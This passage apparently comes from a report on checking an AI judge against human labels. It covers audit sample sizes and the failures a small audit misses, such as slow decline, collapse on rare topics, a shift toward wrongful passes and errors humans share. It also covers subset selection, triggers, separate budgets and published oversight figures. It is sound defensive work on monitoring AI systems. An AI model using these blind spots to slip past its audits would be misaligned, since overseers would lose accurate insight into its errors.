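The calculation assumes that the developer knows the original 90% accurately. If that figure comes from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 540 labels. Later audits should also compare agreement with the original figure, because if the developer resets the baseline every quarter, agreement could fall by one point each time without any audit clearly showing a decline.

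An audit of 250 labels can't reliably detect several kinds of problem:

- **A small decline.** It has only about a 31% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88%. An 80% chance would take about 1,470 labels, or $7,350.
- **A collapse on a rare topic.** If medical questions make up 2% of the items and agreement on them falls from 90% to 40%, overall agreement drops by one point. The audit includes about five medical questions and raises the alarm only 16% of the time.
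- **A change in the direction of mistakes.** Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 90% agreement can still have an average score up to 10 points too high or too low. If its mistakes were evenly balanced and all become wrongful passes, the pass rate rises by 10 points while agreement stays the same. Counting wrongful passes and wrongful failures separately would reveal this.
- **Rare, severe failures.** Finding none in 250 items rules out only rates above about 1.2%.
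- **Mistakes that people share with the judge.** These count as agreement, however large the sample.

Choosing the audit items by a rule can make the audit cheaper. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its level across the whole collection. This reduced the number of human labels needed by 32.5%. But the method no longer guarantees that the estimate is right on average, and it works only if the other models' labels help to identify a typical subset. If all the models share a blind spot, their labels won't reveal it. The minimum audit should therefore stay random, and the developer can use this method for extra checks.

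### Triggers, separate budgets and published figures

A fixed minimum can be too small when the developer most needs information, so some events should automatically release money for more labels. The first such event is an alarm from the regular audit. Another 1,000 random labels would cost $5,000 and measure agreement to within about two points, which is usually enough to tell a real decline from a false alarm.

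The second is a change to the judge, its instructions, the model it grades or the mix of users, after which the old agreement figure may no longer hold. The developer can also stop relying on an agreement figure after a set period, such as six months, until people have labelled a new sample.

Training and auditing need separate budgets. Extra training labels can visibly improve a model, whereas a successful audit may find nothing wrong, so a manager who controls both budgets will be tempted to move money to training. A different team should control the audit budget and keep the audit labels out of training. The audit needs labels on randomly chosen examples, and labels from active selection can't replace them.

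If companies published the share of each kind of decision that people made, outsiders could see that share decline. A useful report would also give the number of random human labels and the date of the latest audit. The human share alone is easy to inflate, since a company could add thousands of permission requests that users approve without reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about human approval of AI-written code, where the amount approved doesn't show how carefully people reviewed it or whether they changed any verdict. Companies should also publish how often people overruled the AI and what share of planted errors people caught.
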